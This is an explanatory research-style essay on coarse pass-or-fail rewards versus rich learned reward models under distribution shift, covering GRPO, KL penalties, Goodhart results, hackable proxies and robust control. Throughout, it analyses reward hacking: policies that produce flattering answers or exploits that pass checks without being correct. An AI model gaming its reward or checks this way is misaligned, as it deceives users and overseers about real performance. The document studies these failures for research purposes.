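# Coarse rewards and rich learned reward models under distribution shift

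## What coarse and rich rewards are, and what can shift

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by scoring its actions, with a score called the reward, and adjusting the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The system being trained is called the policy, a rule that gives a probability to each action available in a given situation. For a chatbot, the situation is a user's prompt and the action is usually the whole answer.

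Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates the process with an untrained thermostat. It earns one point for each moment the room is within two degrees of 70°F and nothing otherwise. At first it turns the heater on and off at random, but over many trials it learns to heat the room when it is cold.

The designer of such a device presumably cares about the comfort of the people in the room, which a thermometer only approximates. Their comfort is the true reward, which is usually unavailable during training. The thermometer reading supplies the proxy reward, the score that training uses. The two may agree for years, then diverge when somebody moves the thermometer above a radiator.

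Designers can choose among proxies for the true reward. A coarse reward makes few distinctions, such as pass or fail. A rich reward makes many, such as a continuous score that reflects accuracy, tone and clarity together. It is an open question which kind keeps tracking the true reward when conditions differ from those the designers tested, and the answer matters in practice because developers of language models now use both.

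### Turning human choices into a score

For most real tasks, nobody can write down the reward. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed first learning from people what to achieve, then using reinforcement learning to find out how to achieve it. They assumed that a model can learn users' intentions accurately enough and that judging an outcome is generally easier than producing it.

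The usual raw material is comparisons. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, showed people pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour and asked which was better. For a chatbot, the pair consists of two answers to the same prompt. A formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model, links these choices to scores. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of answers A and B. The model assumes that a person prefers A with probability

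P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Christiano and colleagues compared this to chess, where the gap between two players' Elo ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

To build a learned reward model, developers typically take a language model, add a small layer that outputs a single number, and adjust the whole network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the person's choice. The penalty is 0.13 if the chosen answer scores two points higher than the other answer, and 2.13 if it scores two points lower.

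The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 100 to every score changes no prediction, and a score of 7 means nothing by itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, therefore recommends testing a reward model on comparisons held back from training and on the behaviour it produces, rather than treating its output as an absolute measure of value. The formula also assumes that preferences never form cycles, that a single number can capture them, and that they do not depend on who is judging. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that real data often violate these assumptions.

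The labels are also much cruder than the scores. Lambert reports that even when people rate how much better one answer is, developers usually keep only which answer they preferred. Meta used the strength of preference for its Llama 2 models but dropped it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains. A reward model therefore produces its fine-grained scores by interpolating between many either-or judgements. Those scores are probably most reliable for answers similar to the ones people compared.

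### Program checks and group-relative training

For some tasks, a fixed program can score the response. Suppose the prompt asks for the sum of the prime numbers below 20. The policy writes its final answer in a marked box, a program extracts it, and the reward is 1 if the answer is 77 and 0 otherwise. For code, the check is usually a set of unit tests, which run the submitted program on inputs with known outputs. A single failure commonly makes the reward 0, although some developers give partial credit for the share of tests passed.

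A model can learn a lot from such a coarse reward. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) trained a language model, R1-Zero, with rewards only for correct answers and correct formatting. Its accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

A score changes nothing until an algorithm converts it into an update. DeepSeek used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which an earlier paper from the company, *DeepSeekMath* (2024), introduced. The policy writes several answers to the same question, 16 in the case of R1-Zero. The algorithm scores each one, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation:

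advantage of an answer = (its reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely, with a cap on how far any single step can go. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) gives the example of a group of four answers that score 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1.

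If all four answers are wrong, or all four are right, every score equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the question contributes nothing to learning. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) derives this as a general property of the method, which learns nothing from questions that are too easy or too hard for the current policy. *TSPO* (2026), a study of models that answer questions by searching over several turns, found that throughout the training of a 7-billion-parameter model, at least 40% of the groups of five answers contained only wrong ones.

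Graded scores break these ties, since two wrong answers can be wrong by different amounts. Verma recommends partial credit for this reason, but warns that graded rewards give a policy more ways to raise its score without getting more answers right. Graded scores can also amplify noise. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, scores of 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51 produce the same advantages as 1, 0, 0 and 1. If the 0.01 difference is noise in a learned reward model, it changes the policy as much as a full-point difference would. The variant Dr. GRPO omits the division, so small differences have small effects.

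### Four properties behind one contrast

The distinction between coarse and rich rewards combines four properties: the reward's source, which may be a program, a learned model or a person; its number of levels, from two to a continuous range; how often it arrives, such as once per task or at every step; and how many considerations it covers. The table describes five common rewards by all four properties.

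| Reward | Source | Levels | How often | Considerations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit test | Program | Two, or the share of tests passed | Once per finished program | One: behaviour on the tested inputs |
| Thumbs-up | A person, or a model trained to predict the click | Two | At most once per answer, when the user bothers | Whatever the user noticed |
| Preference model | Learned from comparisons | Continuous | Usually once per answer | Many, blended into one number |
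| Shaped robot reward (extra points for progress) | Usually a hand-written formula | Continuous | Every time step | Few, such as distance to the target |
| Rubric (a written list of criteria) | People write the criteria, a language model grades them | Several, depending on the points available | Usually once per answer | As many as the list names |

A thumbs-up has as few levels as a reward can have, but it can reflect several qualities, since a user may click it because the answer was correct, friendly or short. A shaped robot reward may arrive many times a second, to several decimal places, and measure only the distance between a gripper and a cup. Learned rewards can also be narrow. The reward model in *DeepSeekMath* was trained on labels that recorded only whether an answer was correct. Process reward models, which score each step of a chain of reasoning, give frequent feedback but often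 use just three levels (correct, neutral or incorrect).

The final training of DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero, combined several of these types. DeepSeek-AI used program checks for mathematics and code, a graded program score for the share of words in the target language, a helpfulness model trained on 66,000 preference pairs, and a safety model trained on answers labelled "safe" or "unsafe". The company used the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the second stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking, meaning behaviour that earns proxy reward without doing what the designers intended. It had already decided against using learned reward models for reasoning tasks for the same reason.

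This account of a large training run is valuable, but it doesn't establish why the helpfulness model was easier to exploit than an answer check. The two differ in source, levels and breadth, and any of these differences might be the reason.

### Three kinds of shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the situations in which people built or tested a reward and those in which they use it. The simplest case is new inputs or a new environment, which can occur without any change in the policy. For example, the thermostat moves to a house where the afternoon sun warms the sensor. A reward model fitted to comparisons of English essays is used to score legal letters in Finnish. Code passes unit tests written for short lists, then has to sort very long ones.

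Policy-induced shift comes from training itself. *DeepSeekMath* observes that a policy's answers closely resemble its starting model's early in training and differ more later. If people compared only the starting model's answers, the reward model will later score text unlike anything they judged. Training also pushes the policy specifically towards answers the reward model rates highly, including those it rates highly by mistake.

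Researchers measure this movement with KL divergence. For each possible answer, take the natural logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one, weight the result by the new probability, and add up. The unit is the nat. Suppose a policy can give either a plain or a flattering answer, each with probability 50%, and training raises the flattering answer to 90%:

KL = 0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.5) = 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37 nats

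If the flattering answer had started at 1% and risen to 90%, the divergence would have been 3.8 nats. A high divergence thus indicates that the policy now favours behaviour it once rarely produced, and a reward model is likely to have little data on such behaviour.

Developers often subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward. OpenAI did so in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) to limit overoptimization, the stage of training at which the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward falls. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) describes the penalty as a way to keep the policy's output close to the samples used to train the reward model. But KL divergence cannot distinguish improvement from flattery. In the example, a move to 90% plain answers also measures 0.37 nats. KL divergence also stays at zero when the world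 changes and the policy does not.

Finally, the reward can stay fixed while the standard or the learning algorithm changes. As an example of a changing standard, Lambert describes how some chatbots in 2023 refused harmless requests, such as how to "kill" a computer process, and how the industry has since settled on refusing a narrower set of harms. A reward model fitted to older labels would still give high scores to refusals that its owners no longer want.

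The learner can also change, though this shift is less obvious. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested it in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. They trained a policy and a reward model together, froze the reward model, and used it to train a new policy from scratch. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, they varied how long the first policy trained alongside the reward model, from 1 million to 8 million time steps. Longer training made the first policy better and the new policies worse. The researchers suspect that the longer runs filled the comparison data with good behaviour, so the reward model learned little about the clumsy movements a new policy starts with.

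The experiments used synthetic preferences and simple tasks, and training length had no comparable effect in the small grid worlds. Even so, the result shows that a reward can seem sound with the policy it was trained alongside and still fail to specify the task for a different policy.

### Graceful degradation, collapse and silence

A reward degrades gracefully if, when a system is trained on it, each small increase in the shift reduces the true reward the system achieves by at most a small, roughly proportional amount. For example, a coding system might solve 80% of its intended tasks under the original conditions, then 77%, 74% and 70% as the shift grows. A system that goes from 80% to 79% and then to 20% has collapsed. Both systems may end up equally bad if the shift is large enough, but a gradual decline gives people time to notice and intervene.

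The definition requires measuring the size of the shift. KL divergence does this for policy-induced shift, but no comparable common scale exists for new environments or changed standards. This makes it hard to say that a reward tolerates one kind of shift better than another.

A third outcome is silence, in which the reward neither misleads the model nor gives it any direction. This happens when a pass-or-fail check marks every answer in a group as wrong. Silence is easier to detect than collapse, because developers can count the groups with identical scores, whereas a collapse may coincide with an excellent proxy score. But silence is also easy to misread. Verma describes almost cancelling the training of a 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics because 70% of its steps showed zero reward, even though the model was learning steadily from the rest.

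A lack of signal from the main check can be harmful. If the total reward has other components, such as points for formatting, those continue to change the policy. A policy that has stopped learning can also perform badly if the world has changed.

### A wrong reward and a wrong goal

A policy can behave badly after a shift even if its reward was correct. Suppose the thermostat also has a light sensor and trains only during winter, when dark hours are cold hours. It might learn to heat the room whenever it is dark. Even a correct reward gives this rule the highest score during training, but on a warm summer night the rule overheats the house. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, which means that a policy trained with a correct reward pursues the wrong goal in new situations.

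Leike and colleagues make a related distinction between the alignment of the reward model and the alignment of the policy. If the reward can still be computed in the new situation, we can tell which of the two failed by using that reward to score the bad behaviour. The thermostat's reward gives the overheated room no points, so the fault lies in what the policy learned, and the natural remedy is to train it across more seasons. If the reward gives the bad behaviour a high score, more training on the same reward tends to entrench that behaviour.

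## Theory: what happens when an imperfect reward is optimized

Even if training produces a policy that pursues exactly the reward its designers chose, the policy can still do badly, because that reward is only a proxy for the true reward. How much true reward the policy gains or loses depends on how large the proxy's errors are, where they occur and how hard the policy optimizes.

### Ordinary noise and extreme errors

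The mildest kind of error is random noise unrelated to quality. Write X for an answer's true reward and Z for the noise, so that the proxy score is X + Z. Picking high scorers then selects partly for quality and partly for luck, which is why the student who tops one exam usually does a little worse on the next. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the effect. With both averages set to zero, it is

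expected true reward = proxy score × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

where Var is the variance. If quality and noise vary equally, an answer that scores 4 points above average is on average 2 points better. If the noise has three times the variance of quality, the answer is 1 point better. The formula requires quality and noise to be independent and quality to follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). It is exact if the noise is normal too, and approximately right if the noise stays within a narrow range.

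Under these assumptions, more optimization always helps, but by less than the score suggests. Noise of this kind therefore can't explain the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues observed in language models. The formula also doesn't imply that coarse or rich rewards are inherently better. Extra reward levels help if they record real differences in quality and hurt if they mostly record the grader's mood.

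Extreme errors in a reward change the result of optimizing it. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Financial returns are a standard example, while the bell curve is light-tailed. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that if a reward's scores are heavy-tailed under the starting policy, there are policies with arbitrarily high average scores and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy.

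Suppose the probability that an answer from the original policy scores above t is 1/t², so one answer in a million scores above 1,000. A new policy that gives such answers 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves like the original, raises the average score by about 20 points with a KL divergence of 0.08 nats from the original. If the new policy instead gives answers that score above a million once in every 100,000 answers, the average again rises by about 20 points, but the divergence is only 0.00015 nats. With normally distributed scores and a standard deviation of one point, a divergence of 0.08 nats can raise the average by at most 0.4 points.

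A policy can raise its average score by very rarely producing answers with extreme scores and otherwise behaving like the policy it started from. If those scores are errors and true reward is light-tailed, the new policy is hardly better than the original. A KL penalty doesn't prevent this, because the policy barely changes. Filtering can also fail. Kwa and colleagues show that when the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average quality of the answers kept approaches the unfiltered average as the score threshold rises. This happens because an extremely high score then almost certainly comes from a large error on an ordinary answer.

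Light-tailed errors are much safer. If they are independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, true reward grows without bound as the KL penalty weakens. Kwa and colleagues found that scores from two open reward models mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched for text that one of the models scored too highly. The best text they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add over 13 nats of KL divergence and gain less than 0.03 points.

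The independence assumption is more doubtful. In one of their counterexamples, quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the proxy is exact except for answers within one point of average, where it adds noise with a standard deviation of 2. Although this noise is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality, the very highest scores belong to near-average answers, so selecting for those scores brings expected quality back to the average.

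A pass-or-fail reward avoids the heavy-tail failure because its error can never exceed one point. To raise its average score by 0.1, a policy has to shift at least 10% of its probability from failing to passing answers, which requires a KL divergence of at least 0.02 nats from the original policy. Coarse rewards have this protection because they are bounded, not because they have few levels, so a learned reward model with outputs limited to between 0 and 1 has it too. But bounds can distort the goal. Kwa and colleagues describe a stock-trading agent whose clipped reward gives it no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

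### What a reward leaves out

Errors can also be systematic, as when a reward ignores something people care about. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a world with limited resources and several valued attributes, only some of which the proxy covers. In their example, a content recommender affects ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true reward is the sum of these four attributes, whose squares can total at most 100. The proxy counts only ad revenue and engagement quality.

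Suppose the system starts with values of 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a true reward of 16, and that no attribute can fall below zero. As the recommender shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, the values reach 5, 5, 5 and 5, where the true reward is at its maximum of 20. But the proxy can still rise, so the recommender continues to 7.07, 7.07, 0 and 0. The proxy has then risen from 2 to 14.1, while the true reward has fallen to 14.1, below its starting value of 16.

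The floor at zero limits the damage here. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if an omitted attribute can fall far enough, optimizing any fixed incomplete proxy eventually pushes true reward below any chosen level. Their proof assumes that, for every level of true reward, the set of feasible states at least that good is compact. Loosely, any large enough change to the world is either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns tend to produce this condition. The result holds for any method that pushes the proxy to its limit.

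This is a strong argument against narrow rewards, but not against rewards with few levels, because a finely graded reward can be just as narrow.

A proxy reward can also fail when it includes every attribute people value but weighs them differently than people do. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a restaurant agent whose reward rises with both meals served and customer satisfaction. With the wrong weights, the agent buys the cheapest ingredients and serves as many meals as it can, sacrificing satisfaction completely.

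Their theorem concerns the frontier, the states in which no attribute can improve without another getting worse. Some proxy of this kind will drive true reward down to a given level or lower if and only if some state on the frontier has true reward that low. With a complete list of attributes, the agent at least wastes no resources, because it always ends up on the frontier. But a rich reward needs the right weights as well as the right attributes, and a model fitted to comparisons has to infer those weights from the trade-offs people happened to judge.

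Extra detail in a reward can do harm if it treats a step towards the goal as valuable in itself. In the main example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent earns a large reward M at its final goal but must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. Adding a reward of M/20 at an intermediate goal makes it optimal to stay there forever, because the agent collects the smaller reward continuously. A small error in a shaped reward can therefore change the best policy completely.

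### How accurate a proxy must be

These failures raise the question of whether any proxy is safe to optimize. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines a proxy as hackable if switching from some policy to another would raise the proxy reward but lower the true reward.

They proved that if policies may choose actions at random, an unhackable proxy must rank all policies exactly as the true reward does, unless one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score. A simplified version of the argument mixes a policy that is best under both rewards with one that is worst under both, following the best with some probability and the worst otherwise. Suppose a third policy, P, scores the same as a mixture with a 30% chance of the best policy under the true reward, but the same as a 50% mixture under the proxy. Switching from a 40% mixture to P then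 raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward.

Training on a pass/fail check can favor the worse policy even when the pass mark is in exactly the right place. Suppose essays are worth 0 to 10 points and the check passes those worth at least 5. One policy always writes essays worth 4, so it never passes. Another writes a 6 half the time and a 0 otherwise. Its essays are worth only 3 on average, but training favors it because it passes 50% of the time.

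If the agent has only a finite number of policies to choose from, however, useful unhackable proxies always exist. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, worth 1, 1.5 and 2 points. Counting clean rooms is a safe proxy because any two rooms are worth more than any one. If the kitchen is worth 3, the count becomes hackable, because cleaning the attic and bedroom gives a higher count than cleaning only the kitchen but is worth less (2.5 points). A coarse reward is safe in this setting as long as the differences it omits never outweigh the ones it includes.

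The general theorem applies equally to coarse and learned rewards, so it doesn't show which is better. It is also very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. One pair of misranked policies makes a proxy hackable, even if training would never find them. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines hacking more practically, as optimization that breaks the correlation between proxy and true reward and leaves the policy worse than the one it started from.

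Developers of learned reward models usually measure accuracy on held-out data. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) proved that a sufficiently low error on such data guarantees low regret, the shortfall from the best achievable true reward. But they also proved that for any fixed error, however small, regret can still be large under some realistic data distributions, and that similar problems persist when a penalty keeps the policy near its starting point.

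Suppose a reward model is perfect except that it gives 10 points instead of 0 to one kind of answer, which makes up one in 10,000 test cases. Its average error is 0.001 points, but a policy trained to maximize the score will give that kind of answer every time. Fluri and colleagues studied learned rewards, though a program check has the same weakness on inputs that its tests rarely cover.

Cross and colleagues show that a proxy can be almost perfectly accurate and still catastrophic, meaning that optimizing it hard enough, by any method, leads to the worst state. Suppose the world has 100 possible states, none of which people consider perfect. A proxy that is right about 99 of them is catastrophic if it rates the worst state as the best. In a continuous world, a proxy can be catastrophic however high its average accuracy, short of perfection, because the error can be an arbitrarily thin spike.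 These results show only that catastrophic proxies exist. They don't estimate how likely training is to produce one, and Cross and colleagues describe their own spiked example as unnatural.

They also found some reason for optimism, because goals that many outcomes satisfy completely tolerate more error. If people consider 30 of the 100 states perfect, and rate the rest at two or more levels, a proxy has to be wrong about at least 31 states to be catastrophic. It must rate every perfect state too low and a terrible one too high. This supports coarse rewards when people only want a result that is good enough, such as a program that sorts a list correctly, but not when a pass mark hides differences they care about.

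### Fixed objectives and capable agents

How much would designers have to tell a highly capable agent for its reward to be safe? Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, studied this for fixed rewards that score outcomes rather than actions. They compare two kinds of ignorance. A robot with a random policy falls over and lies there, useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximizes a random reward might rearrange the world into something unrecognizable. Marklund and colleagues call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold set between these two levels. To stay above it, the proxy must carry at least this much information about the true reward:

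bits required ≥ D / a

Here a is the chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable outcome if it tried. D is the KL divergence, in bits, between two biased coins. The first coin's probability of heads is the safety threshold. The second's is the average true reward from optimizing an unrelated objective, plus half that reward's standard deviation.

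If the threshold is 0.5 and the second coin's probability is 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If the most attainable outcome has a one-in-a-million chance, the designer must supply at least 4 million bits. By comparison, the 66,000 preference pairs behind DeepSeek-R1's helpfulness model record at most 66,000 bits, one for each either-or choice, and another language model, DeepSeek-V3, made those choices rather than people. Language models also learn about human preferences from ordinary text, however. Marklund and colleagues suggest that a coding agent could require far more information, since describing one safe outcome might take terabytes and the agent might need millions or billions of such outcomes as fallbacks.

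The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning about one reveals nothing about another, and that an outcome's desirability is unrelated to whether it is attainable. Learned reward models depend on generalizing from some outcomes to others, which the first assumption rules out. Marklund and colleagues partly relax it by grouping outcomes into clusters that share a reward, and argue that a safe specification may still need to be just as long. But the clusters remain independent, and human preferences probably have more structure than that. The bound is therefore stronger evidence that a short specification can be dangerous than it is of how long a safe one must be.

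If the bound is roughly right, richer rewards have an advantage because they can carry more information, but no reward in current use carries enough for an unlimited optimizer. The alternative is to limit the optimizer. Marklund and colleagues proved that even with very few bits of information, some proxy combined with the right amount of optimization does better than the best policy chosen without that information. This result requires that policies that look equally good in advance can differ in how well they turn out.

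Designers can also change the reward as they go. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that an incomplete proxy can bring steady gains if people keep resetting it to the attributes that currently matter most, even though each of these simple rewards would fail if left in place. The result assumes that the agent wastes nothing and moves slowly enough for people to react.

### What a pass-or-fail reward converges to

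A KL penalty is one way to limit optimization, and its effect has an exact formula. Let λ be the size of the penalty, and suppose training finds the policy that maximizes average reward minus λ times the KL divergence from the starting policy. The solution is

new probability of an answer = starting probability × e^(r/λ) / N

where r is the answer's reward and N is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, substitute the formula into the objective. For any policy, the objective equals λ ln N minus λ times that policy's KL divergence from the distribution above. The first term is fixed and the second is smallest when the two are identical. Cross and colleagues use the same formula, with 1/λ as the agent's optimizing power.

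Now let r be 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and let p be the starting policy's chance of passing. Every passing answer is multiplied by e^(1/λ) and every failing answer by 1, so the new chance of passing is

p × e^(1/λ) / (p × e^(1/λ) + 1 − p)

As λ approaches zero, this approaches 1. Training multiplies the probabilities of all passing answers by the same factor, so their relative proportions don't change. In the limit, the trained policy is therefore the starting policy conditioned on passing, as if it drew answers from the starting policy and discarded those that failed. Its KL divergence from the starting policy approaches ln(1/p), which is finite.

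This makes the outcome easy to calculate. Suppose every correct answer passes, and 1% of the starting policy's answers are exploits, meaning wrong answers that also pass.

| Correct answers at the start | Starting pass rate | Correct share of passing answers | KL divergence in the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 21% | 95% | 1.6 nats |
| 5% | 6% | 83% | 2.8 nats |
| 1% | 2% | 50% | 3.9 nats |
| 0.1% | 1.1% | 9% | 4.5 nats |

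The tasks get harder from row to row, while the check and the rate of exploits stay the same. A shift to harder tasks can therefore make an unchanged coarse check unreliable, and the problem doesn't show in the pass rate, which reaches 100% in every row. The trained policy in the last row is still right more often than the starting policy (9% of the time against 0.1%), but this may not be progress if a convincing wrong answer does more harm than an obvious failure.

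Optimizing a rich, continuous reward magnifies any difference in score between correct answers and exploits, whether or not that difference is right. Suppose 20% of answers are initially correct and 1% are exploits, and a reward model scores exploits 0.1 points higher. With λ at 0.01, the formula multiplies the odds of an exploit relative to a correct answer by e^10, or about 22,000, so exploits outnumber correct answers by roughly 1,100 to 1. If the model instead scores exploits 0.1 points lower, they almost disappear. A pass-or-fail reward keeps the original proportions among answers that pass, so it cannot make exploits take over in this way, but it also cannot remove exploits that pass.

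Unlike this ideal, real training usually stops well before the limit and learns from small samples. In the last row of the table, a group of 16 answers has a 15% chance of containing an exploit but only a 1.6% chance of containing a correct answer, so early updates mostly reinforce exploits.

Gradient training also favours common answers. In a simple policy with a separate adjustable score for each possible answer, basic gradient ascent raises the score of each passing answer in proportion to its current probability. If the exploit is one fixed answer given 1% of the time, while the correct answers are spread over 1,000 wordings at 0.02% each, the exploit's score initially rises 50 times as fast as that of each correct wording.

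Language models share parameters across answers, so reinforcing one answer also changes others. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analysed this for pass-or-fail training, assuming that the check accepts every correct answer and that training follows the exact gradient. They proved that the exploits' share of passing answers, q, grows exactly when

(h − c) · (c − f) + q × |h − c|² > 0

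The vectors h, c and f are the directions in parameter space that make exploits, correct answers and failed answers more likely. The first term is positive when the features that separate correct answers from failures are even more pronounced in exploits. For example, correct programs might handle a few special cases explicitly, while exploits consist entirely of special cases. The second term is never negative, and it grows with q if the directions stay the same, so exploits can help make further exploits more likely. Training can then raise the pass rate while the number of correct answers falls, which can't happen in the ideal case.

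Moya and colleagues also proved that the training record can't show whether some passing answers are exploits. The prompts, answers, rewards and gradients would be exactly the same if every passing answer were correct, so no monitor that uses only this record can distinguish the two cases, however much data it collects. Distinguishing them requires information from outside the check, such as people auditing a sample of the answers that passed.

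## Robust control: objectives that must hold across many possible worlds

Control engineers usually know what they want, such as a level aircraft, but have only an approximate model of the machine. Robust control is the study of controllers that work across a range of possible machines. Training on an imperfect reward is a different problem, because it can go wrong even in a world that never changes. The main results in robust control suggest that a system becomes robust when its designers state what could be wrong and plan for it, whatever kind of objective they use. These results don't support the common inference that simple objectives are safer than detailed ones when conditions are uncertain.

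### An optimal controller with almost no margin

A feedback controller, such as a thermostat, measures a system and acts to correct it. Its stability margin is how far the real system can differ from the model before the corrections make errors grow instead of shrink. The gain margin is the stability margin for the strength of the controller's action. If a motor can push up to 30% harder than it does in the model before the machine's swings start to grow, the upper gain margin is 30%.

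The linear-quadratic regulator is a standard controller with a very simple objective, which is to minimize squared deviations from the target plus squared control effort. If it can observe the system's full state exactly, the system stays stable as long as the action is more than half as strong as planned, with no upper limit.

Real sensors give noisy, incomplete measurements, so engineers add a filter that uses a model of the system to estimate its state. This combination is called the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) controller. Doyle (1978) showed in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* that it has no guaranteed stability margins.

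Doyle's proof is a counterexample with two state variables, one input and one noisy measurement. Let q be the weight on deviations relative to effort, and σ the intensity of random disturbances relative to measurement noise. Doyle worked out the optimal controller, then multiplied the real strength of its action by m while the filter still assumed m = 1. The system can be stable only if

1 + (1 − m) × d × f > 0 and d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1) × d × f > 0

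where d = 2 + √(4 + σ) and f = 2 + √(4 + q). These two numbers set how strongly the filter and the controller react. If q and σ are both 1, any increase in strength above 5.6% makes the system unstable. If both are 10,000, an increase of 0.01% is enough, as is a decrease of 1%. The margins can be as small as one likes, although the controller is exactly optimal for its model. Doyle noted that engineers had often raised these same two settings in the hope of making their designs less sensitive.

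The objective is the same simple formula with or without the filter, but adding the filter removes the guarantee, so the objective's simplicity can't be what protected the original regulator. Doyle advised engineers to test the margins of each design. He also suggested designing the filter for certain fictitious noises, which in effect prepares it for disturbances that the model leaves out. The choice of noise matters, because stronger disturbances of the kind already in the example made the margins worse.

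### Planning for the worst plausible world

Reinforcement learning researchers usually model the world as a Markov decision process, with states, the actions available in each, a reward for each action, and the probabilities of moving to each next state. Designers often estimate these probabilities from data. Nilim and El Ghaoui warn in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* that the best policy can be very sensitive to errors in the estimates.

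A robust Markov decision process replaces each estimate with an uncertainty set, a collection of probabilities that the designer considers plausible. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, defines a policy's value as its expected reward under the worst member of the set, and looks for the policy with the highest such value:

robust value = max over policies of (min over plausible worlds of expected total reward)

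The algorithm works backwards from the final step. For each action in each state, it finds the plausible probabilities that give the lowest total of immediate reward and future value. It then picks the action whose lowest total is highest. Nilim and El Ghaoui showed that this takes little more computation than ordinary planning.

Working backwards in this way requires that the worst case in one state not restrict the worst case in another. Iyengar calls this rectangularity and acknowledges that it isn't always appropriate. Suppose a delivery robot has to cross a floor whose slipperiness is unknown. A rectangular set allows the floor to be slippery whenever the robot brakes and sticky whenever it accelerates, so the algorithm plans for a floor that can't exist.

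The size of the uncertainty set can come from data. Iyengar includes every distribution whose KL divergence from the estimate is below a limit that shrinks as observations accumulate. With two possible outcomes, n observations and 95% confidence, the limit is about 1.92/n nats.

Suppose a courier can take a ferry worth 8.5 points or a mountain road worth 10 points if it is open and nothing if it is closed. The road was open on 90 of the last 100 days, so its estimated value is 9 points. But the uncertainty set includes worlds in which the road is open only 84% of the time and worth 8.4 points, so the robust choice is the ferry. If the courier instead has 1,000 days of records, with the road open on 900, the rewards and the estimate are the same, but the extra evidence shrinks the uncertainty set. The lowest plausible figure is now 88%, which makes the road worth at least 8.8 points and the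 robust choice.

Caution can lower the average reward. If the road really is open 90% of the time, choosing the ferry earns half a point less per trip on average. Iyengar measured this loss on randomly generated problems in which a decision-maker chooses when to stop a changing process. At 95% confidence, the robust policies earned about 15% less than ordinary ones when the estimated probabilities were correct, but more than 2.5 times as much in the worst case within the uncertainty set. Iyengar suggests that the loss was small because the two kinds of policy differed in only a few critical states. These experiments were preliminary, and the worst-case comparison used the same uncertainty set that was used to compute the robust policies, so it measures the benefit only when that set is right.

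### The KL penalty as protection against reward errors

The same approach applies when the reward is uncertain instead of the world. Developers already use a form of it, perhaps without intending to, when they penalize a policy for moving away from its starting point. Let r be the proxy reward and Δ its error, so that the true reward is r − Δ. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, proved that for a KL penalty of strength λ,

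average r − λ × KL = the lowest possible average of r − Δ, if E[exp(Δ/λ)] ≤ 1

Here E is the average over the starting policy's answers, and the other averages are over the new policy's answers. A policy trained with the penalty therefore behaves as if an adversary could change its reward within a fixed budget.

By a standard inequality, the new policy's average of Δ/λ is at most its KL divergence from the starting policy plus ln E[exp(Δ/λ)]. The budget makes the logarithm zero or less, so the proxy can overrate the new policy by at most λ × KL on average. The adversary reaches this limit by setting Δ to λ × ln(new probability / starting probability), so the proxy overrates exactly the answers that training made more common.

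In the earlier example, the policy's chance of giving a flattering answer rose from 50% to 90%, a KL divergence of 0.37 nats. With λ = 1, the proxy in the worst case overrates flattering answers by ln 1.8, or 0.59 points, and underrates plain answers by 1.61 points. The average loss is 0.9 × 0.59 − 0.1 × 1.61 = 0.37 points, which is exactly λ × KL.

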